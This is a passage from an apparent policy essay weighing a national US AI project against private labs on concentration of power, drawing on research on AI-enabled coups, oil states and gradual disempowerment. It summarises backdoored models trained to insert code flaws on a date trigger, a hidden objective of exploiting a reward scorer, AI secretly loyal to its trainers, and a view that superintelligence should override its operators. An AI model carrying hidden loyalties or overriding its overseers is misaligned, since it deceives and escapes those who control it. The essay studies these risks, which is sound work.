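Forethought is less certain than this list suggests. It calls the paper a rough research note and says the overall effect of centralising is very unclear. Its best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but it gives three reasons this might be wrong. Someone might design a single project that sold its services widely and resisted a coup, though Forethought hasn't seen a convincing plan. Power might concentrate almost as much with several projects if one pulled far ahead. The danger of losing control of AI might also outweigh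 that of dictatorship. Forethought doubts this, but it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many researchers do.

It also argues that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. Doing either well depends on a government competent enough to run a single project or regulate several. So a government that couldn't be trusted to regulate private labs would be a poor choice to run its own. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes a single government project as her starting point, likewise warns that a careless or insecure one might harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

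### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Forethought's worst case is a coup, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson is a researcher at Forethought (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025), so the two papers share a point of view and shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep issuing orders, and technicians have to keep the networks running. Any of them might refuse, stall or warn somebody.

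This happened in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the chamber, and that he hadn't done it. The legislators voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it partly credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. In Peru in 1992, by contrast, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support, and stayed in power for eight more years.

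*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways in which advanced AI could reduce this dependence on people:

- **Systems loyal to one person.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally, and not the law or his office. Nobody would need to hide this if the law let him set the systems' instructions.
- **Hidden loyalties.** The people who train a model could make it secretly serve them. It would pass the buyer's tests and behave normally until the moment came to act.
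- **Exclusive access.** A few people might be the only ones able to use AI that was far better than humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could build up their power with it before anyone else had a comparable system.

Experiments provide some evidence that hidden loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training meant to remove it. This is very different from a model that waits for a coup, but it shows that ordinary training doesn't reliably remove a deliberately planted hidden instruction.

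The argument about replacing soldiers is more speculative. No army can yet run without people, and Anthropic's stated reason for refusing to supply Claude for autonomous weapons was that Claude wasn't reliable enough. But a leader might need to automate only a few units near the capital, because small forces have carried out successful coups when most of the military stayed in its barracks. Much of the work a leader would need done is also office work, where AI is already more useful than on a battlefield.

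### How much do refusals protect?

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, each refuses with a probability of 10 percent, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If AI does most of the work and the order needs only two people, the chance is:

0.9² = 81%

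In this example, each person is as likely to refuse an order as before, but the order now succeeds four times out of five instead of one time in eight.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that people decide independently. Officers attend the same academies, watch the same news and look to each other for guidance. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so their choices depend heavily on what they think others will do. Leaders also choose their subordinates and can replace those who refuse. The table shows how the results of the invented example change under other assumptions.

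| How people decide | Chance that an order needing 20 people succeeds | Chance that an order needing two people succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each refusing 10% of the time | 12% | 81% |
| Half of orders look lawful and each person refuses 2% of the time; half look plainly illegal and each refuses 18% | 34% | 82% |
| Everyone copies one respected commander, who refuses 10% of the time | 90% | 90% |
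| Independently, but the leader can try up to three candidates for each post | 98% | 99.8% |

In the second row, people share an impression of the order, so they tend to refuse or comply together, and there are more occasions when nobody refuses. In the third row, 20 people give no more protection than one. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on refusals, because a leader who can keep replacing people will nearly always find enough who agree.

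But replacing people takes time and attracts attention. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line dismissed Cox. The two refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they warned the public and helped to start the impeachment process that ended Nixon's presidency. To stop Yoon, South Korea's soldiers only had to act slowly enough for the legislature to vote.

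AI systems could remove both kinds of protection. Twenty copies of one model have the same training, so they resemble the people in the third row who all copy one commander. An operator whose request is refused can reword it and try again, and a refusal inside a classified system won't reach the newspapers unless someone has arranged a way for it to get out. The same uniformity could help if developers managed to train a model that reliably refused illegal orders, because every copy would then refuse, which no army has ever achieved. But whoever controls the training could change this, and in a state project that person might answer to the president.

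### A president and a lab's chief executive compared

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson describes three ways of taking power. Someone could subvert the existing military, build up enough force and wealth of their own to overthrow the government, or win office lawfully and then dismantle the checks on it. The third has recently been more common in mature democracies. A head of state could take this third route or attempt a self-coup, seizing powers that the constitution denies them, as Yoon and Fujimori did.

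A lab's chief executive starts from a very different position.

| | Head of state | Chief executive of a private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Existing power | Command of the armed forces, appointments and emergency powers | Early use of the best models and a say in how staff train them |
| Main weakness | Depends on suppliers for the technology | Has no lawful armed force |
| Likeliest use of AI | Replace people who might refuse with systems that obey him | Hide a loyalty in systems that others buy, or keep the best capabilities private |
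| Who could interfere | Officers, officials, courts, the legislature and the labs | The government, rival labs, cloud providers and the lab's own staff |
| How it might look early on | Like modernising the civil service | Like ordinary product development |

A head of state could start preparing a coup more easily than the chief executive of a private lab. The chief executive would have to hide the plan from a state that can search his offices and arrest him, while a president could do much of the preparation openly and justify it as efficiency or national security. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes a similar comparison on a global scale. It finds that a private company is the least likely developer to end up dominating the world, because its government starts with much more hard power and can monitor the company.

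With private labs, the president commands the military, but the engineers who build frontier AI work for companies. A president who wanted AI that was loyal to him personally would need those engineers to build it, and they could leave, sue or talk to reporters. A chief executive with similar ambitions would need soldiers, or at least a military that bought his systems without checking them properly. A national project puts the engineers and the soldiers under one person. This is the strongest argument that a state project would concentrate power, and it holds even without superintelligence or bad intentions at the start.

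Nationalising the labs wouldn't entirely remove the risk, present in private labs, that insiders use AI to gain power. The project would still have a director and a few senior engineers who understood the models better than the president did. One of them could plant a hidden loyalty in the models, and fewer outsiders would be able to find it than at a private lab.

Some of this concentration could happen without a national project. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that even AI supplied by private companies will increase presidential power. His abstract (Law and Technology Workshop, 2025) lists among the causes new emergency powers, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law, propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. He told Executive Functions, a publication on presidential power, that he was thinking of the next three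 to five years of AI, not AGI.

His main point is that a president with capable AI could review federal employees' work in detail, or do without many of them. The US government employs about two million civilians, and no president can read everything they write or check everything they decide. This gives them room to delay, interpret or object to orders, which frustrates presidents of both parties. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) expects AI to come for the federal workforce "sooner or later, in this administration or a future one". *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), a reply to Rozenshtein, considers how a model built around the Oval Office might affect presidential decisions, official records and constitutional limits.

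A president with access to the best AI would be more powerful than presidents are today, whether the government built it or bought it from private labs. With a nationalised project, the president would control the only source of the best AI, but private labs could attach conditions to its use or sell equally good models to Congress.

### Could winning the race end democracy at home?

Supporters of a national project often say that America must reach superintelligence first to protect democracy from China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race could itself destroy democracy.

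They argue that if superintelligence could defeat the Chinese military, including its nuclear deterrent, as supporters of a race to build it assume, then it could also overpower anyone inside the United States. Only a small group would control it, perhaps a company, a project director or part of the national security establishment. That group's decisive advantage over the rest of the country would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Even if nobody attempted one, democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people, because the courts and Congress could not force them to obey.

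Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make this worse. The project would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input, leaving little time to decide who should control the system and which orders it should refuse. They compare such refusals to soldiers' duty to disobey illegal orders, and think a superintelligent system would need principles that override its operators' instructions. They aren't sure that any arrangement could make such a system compatible with democracy. If none could, the best remaining outcome might be a benevolent despot.

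This argument works against anyone who accepts its premise that superintelligence would let its owner dominate a nuclear-armed superpower, because they can't also assume that American judges could restrain that owner. But the premise is unproven, and if progress is gradual and other countries keep up, the domestic danger that Katzke and Futerman describe shrinks too.

An advantage for the state is also not necessarily an advantage for the people operating its AI. The American government has been able to destroy any city in the country since the 1940s, yet no president has ruled by threatening to do so. This shows that military superiority abroad doesn't automatically become control at home, though it offers limited reassurance because AI would be much more useful than a bomb for everyday government. The operators would also have to act together. If using the system required agreement from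 people who answered to different institutions, no single faction would hold the advantage.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also applies to companies, because they include a private company among the groups that might control superintelligence. Their argument is therefore a reason not to race at all. It favours private labs over a state project only if several labs would stay roughly level with each other, or if their government could still stop them.

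### What holds a government back?

The most serious reply to these fears is that a government already works under restraints that a company doesn't. Congress controls its money, judges can overrule it, inspectors can read its files and voters can replace it. The Constitution also binds officials in ways it doesn't bind firms. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon because it had punished the company for its speech and denied it a hearing. If Anthropic had cut off a customer for criticising it, that customer couldn't have sued under the First Amendment. A state project would bring decisions about frontier AI under these constitutional duties.

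The restraints are weakest in national security, where a national project would sit. In *The Thermonuclear Presidency and the Unitary Executive*, Marban observes that Congress's power there is often limited and that courts tend to defer to the executive. The D.C. Circuit deferred when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's label on Anthropic during a military conflict. Secrecy weakens the restraints further. For seven years before 2013, a secret court approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Some members of Congress knew and objected, but classification rules stopped them from telling voters why. A public court ruled in 2015 that no statute authorised the programme, but it could do so only because Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, had leaked documents about it.

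Inspectors depend on the president's willingness to keep them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without the notice to Congress that the law requires. Eight months later a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

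The Supreme Court is also making it harder to keep officials independent. *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* (Bhagwat and Brownstein) describes how the court's conservative majority has been adopting the theory that the president alone must control everything the executive branch does. Supporters argue that this is more democratic because voters can hold an elected president responsible but can't vote out a commissioner. The theory would still be hard to reconcile with a body like the Atomic Energy Commission, whose members a president couldn't dismiss over a disagreement. Washington's closest thing to an AI supervisor today is the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), has no statutory authority.

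Elections are harder for a president to avoid. From January, the Democrats who won Congress in November 2026 will be able to hold hearings and refuse funds, whatever the White House thinks of its inspectors. But elections come every two or four years, and voters can only judge what they know about. If AI research sped up as much as supporters of a national project expect, the important decisions might all be made between two elections.

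### Are several labs really independent?

Forethought relies on several labs to restrain both the government and each other. That would help less if they all gave way to the same president, as the 20 people in the table all copy one commander. By late 2026 all the leading American labs had signed the same White House accord, and they all depended on federal decisions about chips, contracts and exports.

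Even fully independent labs would be a weak check on a president. A president who needs 20 soldiers to carry out an order needs all 20 to obey, but needs only one lab to supply the model. Suppose there are five labs, and each would independently refuse an improper request half the time. All five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time, so the president would find a willing supplier the other 97 percent of the time. A single project with the same refusal rate would refuse half the time. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed this pattern. The company kept its two restrictions, but the military could go to suppliers that accepted all lawful uses.

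This suggests that rival labs are more useful for exposing government demands than for blocking them. Anthropic's refusal led to a public lawsuit, two published rulings and a national argument about surveillance. If a project director had objected inside a classified programme, the public might never have learned what the military had asked for. A director whom the president can dismiss will also refuse much less often than an independent company, and a replacement less often still, so a single project would not necessarily be safer.

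Competing labs also have limited ability to detect hidden objectives in each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Three of four teams found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, and could use the model only as a customer would. Competing labs normally have the same limited access to each other's models, so they might notice odd behaviour without discovering the cause. The hidden objective in this test was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. A loyalty that experts designed to stay hidden could be harder to find.

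That result gives some support to the claim that a single project would be easier to watch. Inspectors with full access to a single project's weights, training records and managers could learn more than the customers of five secretive companies. Congress set a partial precedent in 1946, when it created the Atomic Energy Commission and required it to keep a new joint committee of both chambers "fully and currently informed". The committee became one of the most powerful in Congress, and an enthusiastic promoter of nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1977, after critics had complained for years that it was too close to the industry it supervised.

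A single project is therefore easier to watch only if the people watching it have full access, their own expertise and some protection from the president. All three would have to come from law. Forethought points out that such rules are easier to abandon than competition between companies, because a president may lose nothing by ignoring an oversight rule, while a company that ignores its competitors loses money. Congress could require several private labs to give inspectors the same full access, which would combine better inspection with the chance that a rival, an employee or a court outside the project would make a refusal public.

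On present evidence, a national project would probably concentrate more power in the presidency than several private labs would under the same inspection rules. This conclusion is weaker if the labs do not stay separate. A private company that was years ahead of its competitors and did most of its work for the Pentagon would give a president nearly everything a national project could, possibly without a vote in Congress.

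## Would rulers still depend on their citizens?

A government relies on its soldiers and officials, but it also needs a much larger number of ordinary people to work, pay taxes and, in a major war, fight. Many historians and political scientists think this need explains why rulers gave their subjects rights. If they are right, AI that did most of the work could weaken those rights even if nobody attempted a coup.

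### Taxes, soldiers and the vote

The sociologist Charles Tilly set out the best-known version of the theory in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers fought each other for centuries, and armies were expensive, so they needed money and recruits from reluctant subjects. Collecting taxes by force alone was slow, because people hid their goods or rebelled, so rulers bargained. They recognised parliaments, let subjects bring claims in court and, much later, paid for pensions and schools. Few rulers meant to build a state that answered to its people, but bargaining to pay for wars had that effect.

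Tilly didn't think rulers' need for their people always produces rights. Dutch rulers had to make deals with merchants, who could move their money elsewhere. Russia had less trade to tax, and its tsars got soldiers and grain by letting landlords hold peasants as serfs. The tsars needed peasants as much as any king did, but a serf had little power to withhold anything. Tilly also noticed that after 1945 many new states got weapons and money from the United States or the Soviet Union, which gave them less reason to bargain with their own people. In many of them, the army ended up in power.

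*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of the research, argues that the right to vote spread under similar pressures. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over 30 in February 1918, while it was still fighting Germany. Industrialists also came to need educated workers, which made them more willing to pay for public schools, but von Knebel is less convinced by this explanation because schooling took decades to pay off and any single factory owner gained little. He also doubts that fear of an armed uprising was the main cause, since countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Other scholars disagree with him about revolt, and Earl Grey, a British prime minister, reportedly said he wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

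The theory is better at explaining how people won the vote than why they kept it. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States did so in 1973, and neither government then tried to take men's votes away. Democracy may have lasted because it has other advantages, such as faster economic growth, or because people use their votes to protect their right to vote. The United States already has elections and courts, so the question about AI there is whether citizens could keep their rights after the government stopped needing their labour.

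### What oil did to politics

Oil is the closest thing to a test of the theory. If rulers concede rights because they need taxpayers, then rulers with oil should concede fewer. A state that lives mainly on income from an asset it controls, such as oil, rather than on taxes is called a rentier state. The economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the term to Iran in 1970.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross found some support for three explanations. The first is that governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which reduces the demand for representation. The second is that they can spend more on police and soldiers. The third is that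 growth from oil may not bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil, so comparing the two groups can mislead. A weak dictatorship might also rely on oil because it has failed to build any other industry, in which case bad government would be causing the oil dependence. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid both problems by comparing each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to produce or prolong dictatorship.

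Andersen and Ross replied that this long history hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies owned most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies only after governments had begun to capture the income. This is uncomfortable for supporters of a national AI project, because it suggests that oil did much more harm to democracy when the money went to rulers than when it went to companies. The comparison is limited because oil prices soared at the same time as nationalisation, and the companies were foreign.

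Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of them. The political scientist Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. His explanation is that a government with oil can pay for schools without taxing the rich heavily, so the rich have less reason to fear voters.

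Norway is the usual counterexample. It found its big oil fields in 1969, after more than sixty years as an independent democracy with an honest civil service. The state takes its share through ownership and a 78 percent tax on oil profits, and by 2025 its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana as another success. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions caused the different outcomes. The series also cites stronger evidence from a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic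 did not.

Dictators with oil don't all behave alike either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Oman's ruler didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he faced an armed rebellion in his early years. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that rulers like him build welfare states when they fear revolt.

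### Three arguments that AI would end the dependence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the whole of society. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They argue that firms and governments will replace people with AI once it is cheaper and better, because those that refuse will lose to competitors that don't. There will then be less pressure on these systems to serve people. As people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws. Eventually, even if nobody plans it and no AI rebels, people may be unable to affect what happens to them, or even to feed themselves.

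The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who are less needed will have less influence. Votes can protect people who contribute little to the economy. Retired Americans do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because retirees vote in large numbers. This example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners also have working relatives, younger voters expect to retire one day, and no country has ever consisted almost entirely of people whose labour nobody needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

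Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that AI progress might not continue uninterrupted while human systems decayed. Chip factories and power grids need a functioning society. Decay severe enough to stop investment in AI might also stop the process that caused the decay.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states pay for schools, roads and fair courts because productive citizens bring in more tax. If AI can do nearly every job, that spending no longer earns a return, and the state's revenue comes from the companies that make and use AI. Officials then face the same incentives as the rulers of an oil state. Drago and Laine think this "intelligence curse" would be stronger than the oil curse, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace the civil servants and soldiers whom even oil states need. They doubt that the threat of revolt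 would push rulers to invest in their citizens, as it did in Oman, since a government with advanced AI could spot plots early and defend itself with drones.

This argument treats a government as an investor looking for a return, but elected politicians mainly want votes. A party that closed the schools because they no longer raised tax revenue would probably lose the next election. Drago and Laine accept that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, so their argument is most convincing for dictatorships. They add that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind its rivals. But governments already differ widely in how much they spend on welfare, and competition hasn't forced the generous ones to stop.

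The comparison with oil also assumes that AI will earn a large rent, meaning income well above the cost of production. Oil earns one because supplies are limited and there are few places to drill. Competing labs have to keep their prices down, so much of the gain goes to the models' users. A national project without competitors is more likely to earn a large rent, as oil does, although the owners of scarce chips, land and electricity could earn rents either way.

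Ben Garfinkel's essay "Is Democracy a Fad?" (2021) is about democracy's prospects over the coming centuries. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Other trends of that length have reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and the witch-hunts of early modern Europe. Garfinkel also draws on a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which landowners feared democracy because voters could easily divide up their land. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefited from educated workers, and refusing reform was riskier for them because of city crowds and conscript armies. Garfinkel thinks automation would reverse most of this, because strikes would lose their power, machines could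 put down protests, and voters living on welfare would have good reason to demand the owners' wealth.

He guessed that there was an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now, but warned readers not to take the number too seriously. His historical argument depends on which trends he compares with democracy. Christianity and Islam, for example, have lasted far longer than two centuries. The weakest step in his economic argument is the claim that the rich would have more to lose. The political scientist Carles Boix points out that economic growth can make the rich more tolerant of taxes, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If AI made owners ten times richer, they could give up half their income and still have five times as much as before.

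Boix also argues that owners accept democracy more easily when their wealth doesn't depend on who wins an election. Private owners of AI whose side lost an election might pay higher taxes, but they would keep their companies. If the state owned the AI, the winner would control the technology and all its income, so the people in power would have much more reason to avoid losing.

### If wages fell by half

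The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. About $1.75 trillion came from payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and Medicare, and about $2.65 trillion from individual income tax. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income that people report, so suppose they also produce two-thirds of the income tax. Taxes on wages then come to:

$1.75 trillion + (⅔ × $2.65 trillion) ≈ $3.5 trillion, or 67 percent of federal revenue

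Suppose that AI cuts total wages in half, from about $12 trillion a year to $6 trillion, and that taxes on wages fall in proportion. Employers save $6 trillion. Suppose also that half of this becomes profit for the AI's owners, the rest goes to customers through lower prices and to suppliers of chips and electricity, and other federal revenue stays the same. The table compares private labs that pay the current 21 percent corporate tax, private labs taxed enough to replace the lost revenue, and a state project that keeps the whole profit.

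| Trillions of dollars a year | Before | Private labs, 21% tax | Private labs, 58% tax | State project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 3.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Income from AI | 0 | 0.63 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| Other revenue | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Total | 5.20 | 4.08 | 5.20 | 6.45 |
| Share from wages | 67% | 43% | 34% | 27% |
| Share from AI | 0% | 15% | 34% | 47% |

With private labs and today's tax rate, the government loses more than a fifth of its revenue just as millions of people need help, whereas a state project raises its revenue by about a quarter. The table excludes the tax that shareholders pay on dividends and the price of buying the labs. A state project might earn less than private firms would, but even if it earned a quarter as much, it would bring in $0.75 trillion, which is more than the 21 percent tax raises.

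*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching government budgets for this kind of change. In 2022, all corporate taxes combined made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If private labs paid the 58 percent tax, the share of US government revenue coming from AI would be close to Norway's share from oil. Under a state project, it would be roughly midway between Norway's share and Saudi Arabia's.

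Wage earners lose importance as taxpayers in every version, even if the labs stay private. With private labs, the government would have to bargain with the companies instead. To raise the tax on AI profits from 21 to 58 percent, Congress would have to pass a law against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world. Politicians would need strong public support to do that, which gives them a reason to keep voters on their side. But the companies could also offer to accept a higher tax in return for favourable laws, bargaining as the Dutch merchants did, and the public might get very little from that deal.

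A state project would bring in money without a new tax. If the income went to the Treasury, Congress would still have to approve the spending. But Congress can also let an agency keep and spend what it earns, as the Federal Reserve does, and a project funded that way would need neither taxpayers nor a yearly vote. It would depend only on its own researchers and the firms that supply its chips and electricity. Private labs therefore look safer on this point, as long as the government can tax them. If it can't, it may become too poor to do its job, which would also put people's freedom at risk.

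### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) analyse both dangers in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, using an idea from Acemoglu and Robinson. Liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and suppresses its people. One that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan", which can't keep order or protect rights. The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one more than the other. Industrialisation, for example, made it easier for workers to organise, and democracies adapted with social insurance and formal bargaining between unions and employers.

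Bullock and colleagues define AGI as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of intellectual tasks. They think it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. If the government adopted it faster than everyone else, officials could watch and control people more than ever before. If companies, criminals and insurgents adopted it faster, the government might be unable to collect taxes, run fair elections or stop attacks.

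The framework doesn't compare state and private ownership, but it suggests how their effects would differ. A national project that kept its best models inside the government would strengthen the state but not society, which would push the country towards the despotic Leviathan. Private labs that sold to anyone would strengthen society, including its criminals, and would push the country towards the absent Leviathan if the government were slow to buy their models. If the government also used the models well, the state and society would both grow stronger and the country might stay in the corridor.

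### Surveillance and strict enforcement

A government can regulate only what it can see. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to describe how states make societies easier to see, through birth registers, standard surnames and maps of who owns what. AI would make this much cheaper. Police now usually look at camera footage only after someone reports a crime, because paying officers to watch every screen would cost too much, but an AI model could monitor every camera all the time.

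Cheap monitoring would also change how laws work in practice, because the state could enforce them more strictly. Bullock and colleagues use the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police officers usually ignore it. American regulators could see that the software did it, and had Tesla recall the feature in 2022. Treating human drivers the same way would feel oppressive, because legislators wrote many laws expecting officers to use their judgement. Strict enforcement might at least push legislators to repeal bad laws. Citizens could also use AI to hide from the state, for example through false identities or very complicated finances.

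Some evidence from China suggests that surveillance AI reduces protest. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition technology. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and places that bought more then had fewer protests. Private companies supplied much of this technology, and firms that won the contracts went on to develop more commercial software as well. Private ownership of AI therefore does not protect citizens from this use of it when companies are willing to supply the government.

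### Automated administration and better services

In 2023 American agencies listed more than 1,000 uses of AI. Most sorted data, made predictions or advised officials, and Bullock and colleagues found no AI agents that handled varied and complex tasks without supervision. They expect AGI to lead to "artificial bureaucrats" that could assess evidence and interpret laws as well as a person. Civil servants would mostly supervise these systems. Whoever set the systems' instructions could steer every agency that used them. Bullock and colleagues call this "control centralization" and think it may be the most important danger in automated government.

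Private labs would reduce this danger if agencies used models from different companies, because a flaw or hidden bias in one model wouldn't affect every agency. This benefit would disappear if every agency bought the same model because it was the cheapest.

Automation has already hurt people, even without advanced AI. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a simple calculation to find people it had overpaid, in a scheme later known as Robodebt. The calculation spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so the agency accused people with irregular work of debts they didn't owe. It made unlawful demands of more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned the scheme. If staff had checked each case, they might have caught the mistake much earlier.

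Better AI might prevent some of these errors. The US tax authority audits many poor families who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for its basic software to check. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a more capable system could consider a family's circumstances before starting an audit, and also work through the complicated returns of the rich. That would be fairer and would raise money. But tax authorities also need to act on what a model finds. In one trial of AI for detecting tax fraud, the model identified fake companies and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist, but the tax department had no clear process for using the results.

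In *Leviathan meets the singularity*, Weiss and Lindop (2025) want governments to do more than make existing services cheaper. They suggest asking what an AGI would do if it weren't bound by the divisions between departments, so that one programme might address health, crime and education together. They also warn that technology companies will choose profits over social aims when the two conflict. This is a good reason for officials to decide what public services should achieve, but they can set those aims through contracts without owning a frontier lab.

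People with shorter hospital waits and lower crime would be better off, and some would gladly accept less influence in exchange. Kulveit and colleagues expect early disempowerment to look much like this, with less corruption and better services while protests and public consultations gradually stop affecting decisions. Good services are therefore not a reliable sign that a government still depends on its citizens. In Oman, children are far more likely to survive than they were in 1971, although citizens still can't vote the sultan out.

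## Who holds political power if the labs stay private?

A government that needed its citizens' labour less would still need somebody to supply its AI. If the labs stay private, that supplier will be a company, and its leaders could gain influence over the state without holding office. They could use their best models before outsiders can examine them, choose who else gets access, make officials rely on their services, and pay for election campaigns.

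### Using a model before anyone outside can check it

A lab always has a new model before its customers do. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it wouldn't release a model that good at mathematics for many months. OpenAI published the model's proofs, but outsiders couldn't test the model itself, and the company could have kept its existence secret.

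The most valuable internal use of a model is probably building the next one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's stock-market listing documents that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI. Anthropic also warns investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A lab that succeeded would have a good reason to delay selling its best model, because competitors could buy it too.

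An example with invented numbers shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, and a lab uses each model privately for eight months. Its staff then work with AI that can handle tasks four times as long as the public's AI can:

2^(8/4) = 4

If AI speeds up research so that the doubling takes two months, the same delay gives them a sixteenfold advantage:

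2^(8/2) = 16

A release delay that does little harm today could give a lab a lot of power later, even if its policy stayed the same. Courts, newspapers and legislatures would be unable to keep up with the lab, though a rival lab with an equally good unreleased model could.

American law deals mostly with models that companies release. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed much stricter rules, which Congress has not enacted. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, his plan of November 2026 would require risk assessments of unreleased models and put independent evaluators inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much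 more capable model to develop others.

### Choosing customers and becoming hard to replace

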